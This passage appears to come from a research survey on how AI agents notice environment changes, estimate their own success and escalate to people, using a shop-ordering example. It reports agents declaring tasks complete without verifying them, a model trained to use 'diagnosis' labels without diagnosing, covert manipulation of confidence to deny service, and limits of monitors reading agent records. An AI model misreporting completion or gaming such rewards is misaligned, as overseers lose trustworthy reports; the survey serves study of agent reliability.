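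Whether deferring so often is a fault depends on what it costs. After the rival opened, deferring all 100 orders cost $1,500 a week, compared with $5,100 when the agent followed its old confidence. Deferring every order was the best choice because no forecast reached the 85% that Chow's rule required. If the buyer can handle only 20 orders a week, she should take those with the largest expected savings, and the shop needs a fallback for the other 80, such as repeating last month's order. The agent should place one of those 80 orders itself if doing so has a smaller expected loss than the fallback. Goel and colleagues leave out this comparison because they assume an expert can take over at any time at no cost.

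Frequent abstention can also hide deliberate refusals. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen groups, and so deny them service, while overall accuracy stays high. For example, a software supplier could make the agent abstain more often for stores on a cheaper contract. Rabanser's defense compares stated confidence with actual accuracy on reference data and uses a cryptographic proof to make the check trustworthy. An agent that reports 60% confidence in its forecasts for those stores but is right 90% of the time would fail.

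An agent that abstains when the rules fitting its old data disagree can also stop too rarely. If promotion weeks and ordinary weeks swap demand levels, as in the earlier example with identical calendars, those rules all give the same wrong forecast, and Rejectron declines nothing. SeqRejectron may detect the swap if the agent's observations include recent sales, because the swap produces combinations of sales and promotions that are absent from the old data. SeqRejectron still assumes that the buyer would respond to the same situation in the same way as before.

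## Whether language-model agents notice that their environment has changed

The methods described so far attach a monitor or an abstention rule to a forecasting model. A language-model agent reads its results as text and can reason about them, so it might notice a change without a separate monitor. But Gemini 3 Flash raised a false alarm in the ordering tests by Baek and colleagues, which gives little reason to rely on this ability. Other researchers have tested agents more systematically by changing the environment without telling the agents.

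### From seeing a change to acting on it

An agent can fail at several stages between a change and a good response to it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) separates them as follows. The last column applies them to the shop after the rival opens.

| Stage | What it requires | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Evidence of the change appears in what the agent reads | The sales record shows 50 units |
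| Recognized | The agent treats the evidence as unexpected | It notes that 50 is far below its forecast of 100 |
| Diagnosed | It identifies what changed well enough to choose a response | It concludes that customers have moved to the rival |
| Revised | It changes its approach, and the new approach gets past the problem | It forecasts 50 and stocks 70 |

An agent that reads an error message but doesn't react has only observed the change. Trying something different counts as a revision only if it works.

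Recognition may be enough for handback, since an agent that knows something is wrong can call the buyer even if it can't explain the problem. To keep ordering by itself, the agent has to complete all four stages.

### A hidden rule that changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 256 simulated jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent schedules production. For each work order, it sees eight figures and chooses among four actions, from keeping the current sequence to moving the order to other machines. A hidden rule based on three of the figures determines what each action earns. At first, stronger actions earn more when an order needs more labor, a machine will take longer to recover, and output on the line is falling.

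The agent handles 96 orders in 12 batches. Before each batch, it can test up to 16 orders of its own design and see what every action would earn. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three figures stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. In the scheduling job, forecast machine downtime replaces recovery time, and rising output calls for stronger action instead of weaker.

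Just before the change and again at the end, the researchers ask the agent which figures matter and in which direction. They treat the differences between the two accounts as the agent's reported changes and compare them with the three actual changes: the figure that dropped out, the one that replaced it, and the reversal. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of actual changes that the agent reported and the share of its reported changes that were right. In the scheduling job, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported the dropped figure and its replacement. It missed the reversal, even though it had tried two orders that differed only in the output trend and the results pointed in the new direction. With two of the three changes reported and no wrong ones, it scored 80%.

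The table shows the average scores. Calibrated accuracy measures how well the agent chose its actions, with 0% for random choices and 100% for always choosing the best one.

| Model | Change recognition | Identical accounts before and after | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 12.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 21.9% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44.5% | 29.4% | 52.9% |
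| Qwen3.8 27B | 25.9% | 54.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.8% | 29.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.3% | 44.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 65.6% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 33.3% | 8.1% |

Across all models, agents gave identical accounts before and after the change in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes in which they completed both. Some of these agents had probably never learned the part of the rule that changed, since only 24% of the accounts before the change named exactly the right three figures. An agent that knew only about labor hours, whose effect stayed the same, could give the same account twice because what it had learned was still true. A different account doesn't prove that the agent noticed the change, either. Llama 3.1 8B changed its account in two-thirds of episodes but got almost none of the changes right.

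Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. Those six lost an average of 27 points of calibrated accuracy in the first batch afterward, and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

The most direct way to check for a change is to repeat an old test and compare the results. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode on average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten. A given model generally recognized more of the change in episodes where it repeated more tests (correlation 0.37). But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 16 and recognized less than Gemini did. The shop's agent could use this method by rerunning last year's promotion at the same price and comparing the sales.

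Requiring agents to run more tests didn't help. GPT-6 Luna ran three times as many, and its calibrated accuracy fell from 35% to 32%. Seeing more evidence did help. By default, the benchmark hides completed orders from the agent and shows only what each one earned. When the researchers left the orders visible, calibrated accuracy rose by an average of 10 points across the seven models tested this way. The exception was Qwen3.8 27B, which almost stopped repeating old tests and lost 4 points. Wang, Lai and colleagues suggest that old evidence can mislead models that trust it without rechecking it.

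### A strategy that stops working

Singh and colleagues tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Their method, AGNI, takes a task that GPT-5.5 can complete and identifies an assumption behind the model's approach. It then changes the environment to make that assumption false, but keeps the instructions and grading the same. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails and GPT-5.5 still succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.

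In one task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in some log files. The changed version stores the text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious but didn't find the cause. It repeated the search and concluded that the logs contained no errors or warnings. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, inspected the files in one of its runs, found the new encoding and counted correctly. In another task, a hidden setting prevented a web service from starting. GPT-5.5 built the service, confirmed that the file existed and declared the task complete without launching the service, so it never saw the error.

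Average success across seven models fell from 84% to 53% on the first of three sets of tasks, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. The remaining figures for these seven models come from the first set. A model's success before a change did not reliably predict its success afterwards. GPT-5.4-mini completed 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 89.4% and 74.2%.

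To find out where agents fail, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the stages each run reached. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Grok 4.20 is especially informative because they recognized the change about equally often.

| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

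Grok 4.20 scored 25 points lower on diagnosis than on recognition, while GPT-5.5 scored only 2 points lower. Grok also retried a failed approach, or a superficial variation on it, in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. When Grok revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. Easier problems may be easier to diagnose and to solve, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole difference.

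The comparison also favors GPT-5.5 in two ways. First, it ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok ran in a mode without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini completed 41.5% of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, so effort alone can matter a lot. Second, GPT-5.5 labeled its own runs and may have found its own reasoning easier to follow. The success rates don't depend on these labels, because fixed tests determine whether a task is complete.

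The researchers also ran the changed tasks with an added instruction that disclosed the change but didn't say how to respond. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost success, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. For example, if success had fallen from 90% to 60%, recovering 70% of the loss would bring it back to 81%. An agent that is told about the change doesn't have to notice it or do most of the diagnosis, so this result doesn't show which of those two steps caused more failures. Disclosure didn't recover all of the loss, which shows that agents also fail when they know what has changed. A shop could get some of this benefit just by telling its agent about the new rival before the effect appears in the sales data.

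### Acting on an outdated picture

The changes in AGNI's tasks are in place before the agent starts, but *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment during the task. In one example, an agent arranges an insulin delivery to a clinic, and an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours after the truck leaves. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models tested, completing 35% of the 227 tasks. Four models also attempted a version without the changes, and all four did better, so the changes account for part of the difficulty.

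Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and described three recurring errors, but they don't say how common each one is. Agents often kept following the original plan after the environment had changed, for example by repeatedly requesting a blocked route. Some saw that a step had failed but misread the reason, for instance mistaking a new legal restriction for a technical fault. Others adapted but didn't check the result. One agent moved supplies to where they were needed and stopped, although there still weren't enough. The stages in the earlier table don't fully capture this last error, because a step can succeed and still leave the task unfinished. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it halved its next order after the rival opened but ignored four large orders already on their way.

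*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a much longer period. Each agent managed the finances of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months, starting with $15 million. Every month it could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do nothing. The run ended early if the company ran out of cash. Only 16% of runs by the 11 models survived to the end, and most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favorable to adverse.

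GPT-5.4 examined the company in the first month and rarely checked it again. It did nothing in 99% of months, and none of its runs survived. Qwen3.5 397B kept requesting market analyses and cash forecasts but never closed the books, and it delayed raising money until its cash was nearly gone. Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model, was the only model to survive in most of its runs. Two experienced finance professionals survived every time. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months.

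These failures have more to do with preparing for a downturn than with noticing one. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that starts raising it when conditions worsen may already be too late. Because the economy followed the same path in every run, the timing of the failures doesn't prove that the downturn caused them. An agent that did nothing might have run out of cash at about the same time without a downturn.

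Hui et al. and Han et al. tested models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AdaExploreBench includes newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and even the best of these missed a substantial part of the change. The exact scores will soon be out of date as new models come out.

### Rules that an agent can withdraw

An agent may keep acting on an old belief because nothing forces it to check that belief. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing what the agent has learned as explicit rules outside the language model. Each rule gives the observable result expected from an action under certain conditions. The shop's agent might store the rule that a half-price promotion sells at least 150 units.

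A new rule can't influence the agent's actions until it has made correct predictions in several episodes, with different objects and in separate tests. If a later result contradicts the rule, EvoBelief narrows it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence but stays on record, so that new evidence can restore it. EvoBelief retires a rule completely when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

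The researchers tested this in a simple grid world where an agent has to find the right key, open a door and pick up a box in the next room. After 20 of 40 episodes, a different key opens the door, and nobody tells the agent. Two versions also have rules that a language model wouldn't predict. In the first, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the second, the key unlocks the door but doesn't open it, so the agent has to push it open with empty hands. The table compares EvoBelief with an otherwise similar agent that can't use learned rules, both running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

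| Version | Agent | Success before the switch | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box needs shut door | EvoBelief | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| | No learned rules | 0% | 0% |
| Door needs second push | EvoBelief | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| | No learned rules | 1.7% | 0% |
| Easier control | EvoBelief | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| | No learned rules | 48.3% | 50.0% |

Success before the switch was lower in the first version partly because EvoBelief spent its early episodes experimenting. When the old key failed, the agent retired its rule about the door, experimented again and confirmed a new rule. The researchers had used the first two versions while developing the method. In series of episodes they had held back, EvoBelief succeeded 70% of the time and the other agent 1%. Without deliberate experiments, the important rules never gathered enough support, and EvoBelief did no better than the agent without learned rules.

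A key that no longer opens a door is much clearer evidence that the environment has changed than a week of low sales. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that environments with random outcomes need statistical tests, which the CUSUM and e-process monitors provide, rather than simple counts. They also note that experiments outside a simulation can be costly or irreversible and may need a person's approval.

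### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a model to adapt. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completed tasks, to train Qwen3 8B on equally large collections of tasks. The table shows success on tasks that the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
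| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Each task in both its original and changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Both versions, with the purpose of each action stated | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on the original tasks mostly made the model better at those tasks. Adding changed versions of the tasks more than doubled success after a change without reducing it elsewhere. In the last row, the model also had to label every command as carrying out the plan, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The gains carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where success after a change rose from 2.7% after training on the original tasks to 5.0% after training on both versions.

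A model trained with a different method scored 26.3% on the changed tasks without having trained on any of them. The method also taught the model to predict what the computer would display next, which is the kind of prediction that one-step surprise uses.

Rewarding the model for appearing to adapt worked less well. One reward gave credit when the model labeled a failure as diagnosed or under revision and then tried new fixes. With this reward, the model used these labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success on changed tasks fell from 38% to 25%. A shop that monitors its agent's written reasoning should therefore not take the word "diagnosis" as evidence that the agent has found the cause.

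Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on successful runs from tasks in which the environment changed, after editing out blind retries and adding checks on the current state. After further reinforcement learning, its overall success rate was 27.2%, compared with 10.6% for the original model. That is about as good as GLM-5.1, a much larger model, but well below Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers generated the training and test tasks with the same process, so the gain may be smaller in other environments. Editing the runs also cut the number of actions the model took per task from 33 to 15.

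### Little credit for stopping

Most of these tests reward an agent only for adapting. Every task that AGNI changes still has a solution, so an agent that stops and asks for help fails. In the simulated lending company, nobody can take over from the agent. In AdaExploreBench, an agent may skip a case, but skipping scores zero, the average score for a random choice. Skipping would still have been better for GPT-6 Sol on one production order after the change, where it followed the old rule and lost 0.33 points.

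STT-Arena is a partial exception. In 30 of its 227 tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent succeeds if it recognizes this and tells the user. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 63% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 52%, but GPT-5.4-mini in only 7%. Training raised the 4B model's score on these tasks from 10% to 64%, which accounts for over 40% of its overall improvement. High scores would be more informative with a count of how often the same model wrongly gives up on tasks it could complete.

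The AGNI results suggest how much some agents could gain from stopping. Grok 4.20 recognized the change in 80% of runs but completed the task in only 35.5%, so in at least 44% of all runs it recognized the change and then failed. It therefore succeeded in at most 44% of the runs where it recognized the change. With the shop's earlier costs, an agent should act only if it has at least an 85% chance of being right, so Grok should hand over as soon as it recognizes a change. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives a success rate between 68% and 92% after recognition, so the right choice is less clear. Handing over every time it recognized a change would also give up its successes in at least 55% of all runs.

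That calculation covers only environments that had changed. The researchers labeled the stages only for changed tasks, and AdaExploreBench requires a single account when the rule stays the same. So neither result shows how often an agent reports a change that hasn't happened, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the ordering tests. A shop that relies on its agent to report changes would need to measure this rate first, for example by running the agent on past sales from a period when nothing changed.

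## Agents' estimates of their own success and the decision to escalate

Under Chow's rule, an agent acts only if its chance of being right is high enough, so it needs an estimate of that chance. A language-model agent can give one as a percentage. Many tasks take several steps, and for these the agent needs to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. Suppose the shop's agent now runs entire promotions. It forecasts demand, chooses a supplier and sets the price, and a mistake in any of these steps ruins the promotion.

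### From single steps to the whole task

If the agent is right about demand 90% of the time and right about the supplier 90% of the time, it has an 81% chance of getting both right, provided the two kinds of mistake are independent. The chance rises to 90% if the mistakes always happen together, for example because the same cold spells cause both, and falls to 80% if they never do.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

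chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

An agent that estimates its chance of finishing a task by multiplying its confidence in each step can be wrong when the steps aren't independent. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin toss, and each succeeds half the time. The product is 25%, but the true chance is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell a task that often succeeds from one that never does. The possible error grows with the number of steps. For 20 steps at 90% each, the product is 12%, but the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

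The correct way to estimate the chance of completing a task is to multiply the chances that each step succeeds, given that all earlier steps did. This requires records of runs that had no mistakes before each step, but few runs of a long task reach the later steps without a mistake. The calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the task, although some agents can correct their mistakes.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no mistakes, but the actual rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

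After each step, the models were also asked to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. Qwen's estimates were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B's were 30 points too high at first and 83 at the end. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 41 is probably failing, but the estimates didn't reflect this.

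A baseline that used only the number of steps taken identified failing runs better than Qwen's or Llama's estimates of their own success. Given one step from a successful run and one from a failed run, the baseline ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. Qwen's estimates ranked 53% correctly and Llama's 29%, which is worse than guessing. On shorter tasks that involved looking up facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates ranked runs better than the step count did, but they were too high at every step. A shop should check whether its agent's estimates beat a step count before relying on them.

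### Overconfidence before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the model had finished. This agent could read the code but not run it. In another version of the final review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

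| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Agents' estimates of their own success fell during the work about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent that handed control back to the user whenever its estimate dropped would be about as likely to interrupt a good run as a bad one.

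Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates either. For all three models, the estimates made beforehand were slightly better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success than the ordinary reviews afterward, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One agent gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

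Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong. Adjusting the ordinary estimates to match known outcomes reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for wrong solutions, which suggests the search uncovered real problems, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

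Agreement among the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome (success or failure) for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Training confidence against final outcomes

A model can also learn to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that gives, at every step, the probability that its current attempt will succeed. Once the attempt ends, each of these estimates earns a reward of

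1 − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, a confidence of 90% earns 0.35 on average, 50% earns 0.75 and 20% earns 0.84. No other confidence earns more than 20% does, so the agent does best by giving the true probability.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld with four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. But the agent could have achieved much of this improvement by lowering its confidence at every step, without learning to tell which attempts would succeed. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts run longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration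 error.

The training also raised the share of pairs ranked correctly over the first three steps of each attempt, from 69% to between 74% and 79%. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the share was 61% before training and 59% to 66% after, which is no clear improvement. The agents had mainly learned which tasks are hard, and less about which attempts are failing.

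Such an agent could help the shop decide which promotions to give the buyer from the start, but not when to take over one that is going wrong. Even its help with the first decision may be small. When Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was about 36% without training and 35% to 36% with it.

In a second simulation, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at telling apart attempts at the same task, but only during the first three steps. The advantage disappeared over the full run, and Hathidara couldn't establish whether the confidence reward had caused the early improvement.

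Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs from three environments and compared its confidence with a formula based only on the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output. The table shows the share of pairs that each ranked correctly.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Steps and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 52% | 68% | 79% |
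| TextWorld | 58% | 72% | 86% |
| WebShop | 46% | 85% | 80% |

The formula did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. But the confidence contained some information of its own. After Hathidara removed the part that steps and length could explain, the remainder still ranked 63%, 68% and 81% of pairs correctly.

### When models choose to escalate

An agent with a good estimate of its own success can still choose poorly when to escalate, meaning to pass a decision to a person or a stronger model. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Each case came with an accuracy figure, for example that a simple rule was right for 91% of similar applicants.

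They varied this figure to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted trend, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. Size didn't predict the threshold, and models from the same company could differ widely. GPT-5-nano's threshold, for example, was 91%.

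If a wrong order costs the shop $100 and the buyer's time costs $15, as before, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 85%. An agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would usually place an order that had a 60% chance of being right, at an expected cost of $40. One with Llama's threshold would send most staples to the buyer for $15 each, even though acting on a forecast that is right 95% of the time costs only $5 on average.

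DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. A bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, so an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act when its true accuracy is only 75%, even though the shop wants 85%.

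The researchers also tried to correct the models' decisions by telling them that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice when they had the accuracy figure.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
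| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only with both changes. With more reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted too often.

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples of reading the accuracy figure, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The tuned model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including in film recommendation, which was not in its training data.

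Without the accuracy figure, the tuned model's score fell from 100% to about 84%. Training had taught it to use an accuracy estimate but not to produce one, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98%, and any figure in that range leads the model to escalate. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters more, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

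### How long to wait before escalating

During a long task, the agent can escalate now or continue and learn more. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent weighs the downside of stopping now against the value of waiting. The agent takes its usual success rate as its first estimate and updates that estimate after every step, using likelihood ratios as CUSUM does. It learns from past runs how strongly each sign of uncertainty predicts failure.

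The simplest rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. The agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is below

q − (cost of escalating)/(cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining steps)/(cost of an error)

where q is the chance that the person or stronger model taking over gets it right. Suppose the buyer is right 95% of the time and the agent's remaining steps cost $5. With the shop's other costs, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.15 + 0.05, or 85%. It falls to 80% by the last step.

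This rule leaves out what the agent could learn by waiting. To include it, Shaikh works backward from the last step. At each earlier step, the agent compares the loss from escalating now with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss from choosing well afterward.

In a simulation, the agent succeeded 60% of the time on its own and could escalate to a model that was right 90% of the time. The simple rule escalated 68% of cases, nearly all of them after the first of 40 steps, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The full calculation kept the threshold below 10% until the last step, when it rose to 75%. It escalated 40% of cases, and 96.0% of the answers were right.

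Waiting was worthwhile because each step used few resources and an error did no harm until the end. But an agent that places orders may do damage while it waits. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected result of intervening with that of continuing, instead of considering only the risk of failure. Suppose two orders each have a 30% chance of being wrong. The shop can cancel the first until Friday, but the second is for fresh fish already on its way, so calling the buyer helps only with the first.

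Their ALFWorld runs show that an agent can quickly lose the chance to recover from a mistake. In runs with a mistake, Qwen made its first one about a third of the way through on average, and its confidence in that step averaged 86%. The agent later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% succeeded, because it had used up too many of its 50 steps.

Late escalation can also make a person's job harder. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where human workers could take over chats from an AI agent. When they took over because of the agent's technical limits, chats lasted 19% longer than comparable ones handled entirely by people, but service quality was about the same. When they took over after the customer had become upset, chats lasted 41% longer and the workers were much less able to restore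 quality.

If the buyer's time is limited, the shop can instead choose how many tasks to escalate. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, with one check before the task and another after every action. To escalate 20% of tasks overall and 10% at the start, the later check has to escalate 11% of the rest. *LEASH* sets the later check's threshold from the highest uncertainty in each past run, because one uncertain action is enough to trigger escalation. These percentages hold only while new tasks resemble the past ones. After a regime change, the buyer might receive far more tasks than she can handle, or hardly any if the agent is confidently wrong.

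### Whether the estimates survive a change

Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, miscalibration adds at most the cost of a wrong action times the average error in the agent's estimate. If the estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average and a wrong order costs $100, the extra cost is at most $10 per order. The bound can be much larger after a regime change, when an agent can be confident and still be wrong most of the time.

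In Shaikh's simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of failing runs produced the same signals as successful ones. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help.

A test on real models did not include such a change. Shaikh had a small coding model hand over to a larger one when its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. On 257 short programming tasks, this raised the share solved from 62% to 75%, with about as much generated text as the small model produced alone. Shaikh fitted and tested the estimates on different tasks from the same benchmark. The test also used a fixed threshold instead of the full calculation.

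Most of the other results also come from unchanged conditions. Kaddour and colleagues used one set of coding tasks, and Lin and colleagues didn't alter their agents' environments. Hathidara retrained the agent for each environment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested their tuned model in a new domain, but gave it the accuracy figure there. AGNI and AdaExploreBench changed the environment, but measured whether agents noticed and adapted, not whether the agents' estimates of success stayed accurate.

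Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a different kind of shift by applying a prediction program to coding agents that were not in its training data. The program had learned to predict from the early steps of a run whether an agent would succeed. The data covered ten models and about 5,000 runs on the same 500 tasks. Cao found no general breakdown, but the program overestimated GPT-5-mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. These errors persisted across several checks. A second benchmark was inconclusive, partly because the program's estimates for GPT-5-mini were never high enough to count as predictions of success. The result matters to a shop that replaces the model behind its agent, but it doesn't show what happens when the shop's customers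 change.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested, on single questions, whether corrections to a model's confidence still work on new data. One version still helped when the language of the math problems changed, with a calibration error of 0.08 compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. Another version was well calibrated on its original data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it between math datasets, so a correction learned under old conditions can be worse than none.

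None of these studies followed an agent's estimates of its own success through a regime change, so the shop has little reason to expect an agent trained on last year's outcomes to lower its confidence when a rival opens. The shop can monitor these estimates like any other forecast, by comparing them with outcomes.

The shop can also calculate the agent's accuracy and give it the figure, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tuned model used such figures well. The figure has to be recent. In the earlier example, the agent's accuracy on staples fell from 95% to 40% when the rival opened. After three good years and one bad week, its average accuracy is still 94.6%, so an agent given that average would keep ordering. An agent given only the latest week's figure would call the buyer, but about a month late with a four-week feedback delay.

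## Handing control back to people or to a safe fallback

When an agent's forecasts stop working, someone or something else has to take over, and the transfer has delays and risks of its own. If the reordering agent's monitor raises an alarm on a Monday morning, the handback could go like this:

1. The alarm stops the agent from placing orders on its own forecasts.
2. The shop switches to a fallback rule and cancels any orders it still can.
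3. The agent gives the buyer the stock levels, the orders already on their way, its recent errors and the estimated date of the change.
4. The buyer checks this information and takes over the ordering.
5. The agent keeps forecasting but places no orders.
6. Once its new forecasts have proved reliable, the agent starts ordering again, a few products at a time.

Control passes to the fallback rule first and then to the buyer, because she may not see the alarm for hours. Dai and colleagues argue that a fallback should be an operating mode designed in advance rather than improvised. They also recommend logging the trigger, the action and the reason for every escalation.

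The buyer needs some information that doesn't come from the agent. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a monitor that reads only an agent's records can't tell whether the agent still serves its goal if a good run and a bad run would leave the same records. This result is much like the earlier two-worlds argument. In the shop, similarly, sales of 50 units could mean that customers have left or that half of the stock never reached the shelf, and the buyer can find out which by walking through it.

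### Choosing a fallback

After an alarm, the shop can stop ordering, limit the agent's orders, use a simpler rule or call the buyer. The table gives the profit from each choice over the next four weeks. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that deliveries arrive the same day and demand is the same every week. The agent had been stocking 120 units. As before, each sale earns $4 and each leftover unit costs $1 a week. The buyer forecasts demand correctly, keeps 20 units spare and costs $15 per order.

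| Response to the alarm | Demand fell to 50 | Demand still 100 (false alarm) | Demand rose to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following the old forecasts | $520 | $1,520 | $1,920 |
| Order nothing | $260 | $80 | $0 |
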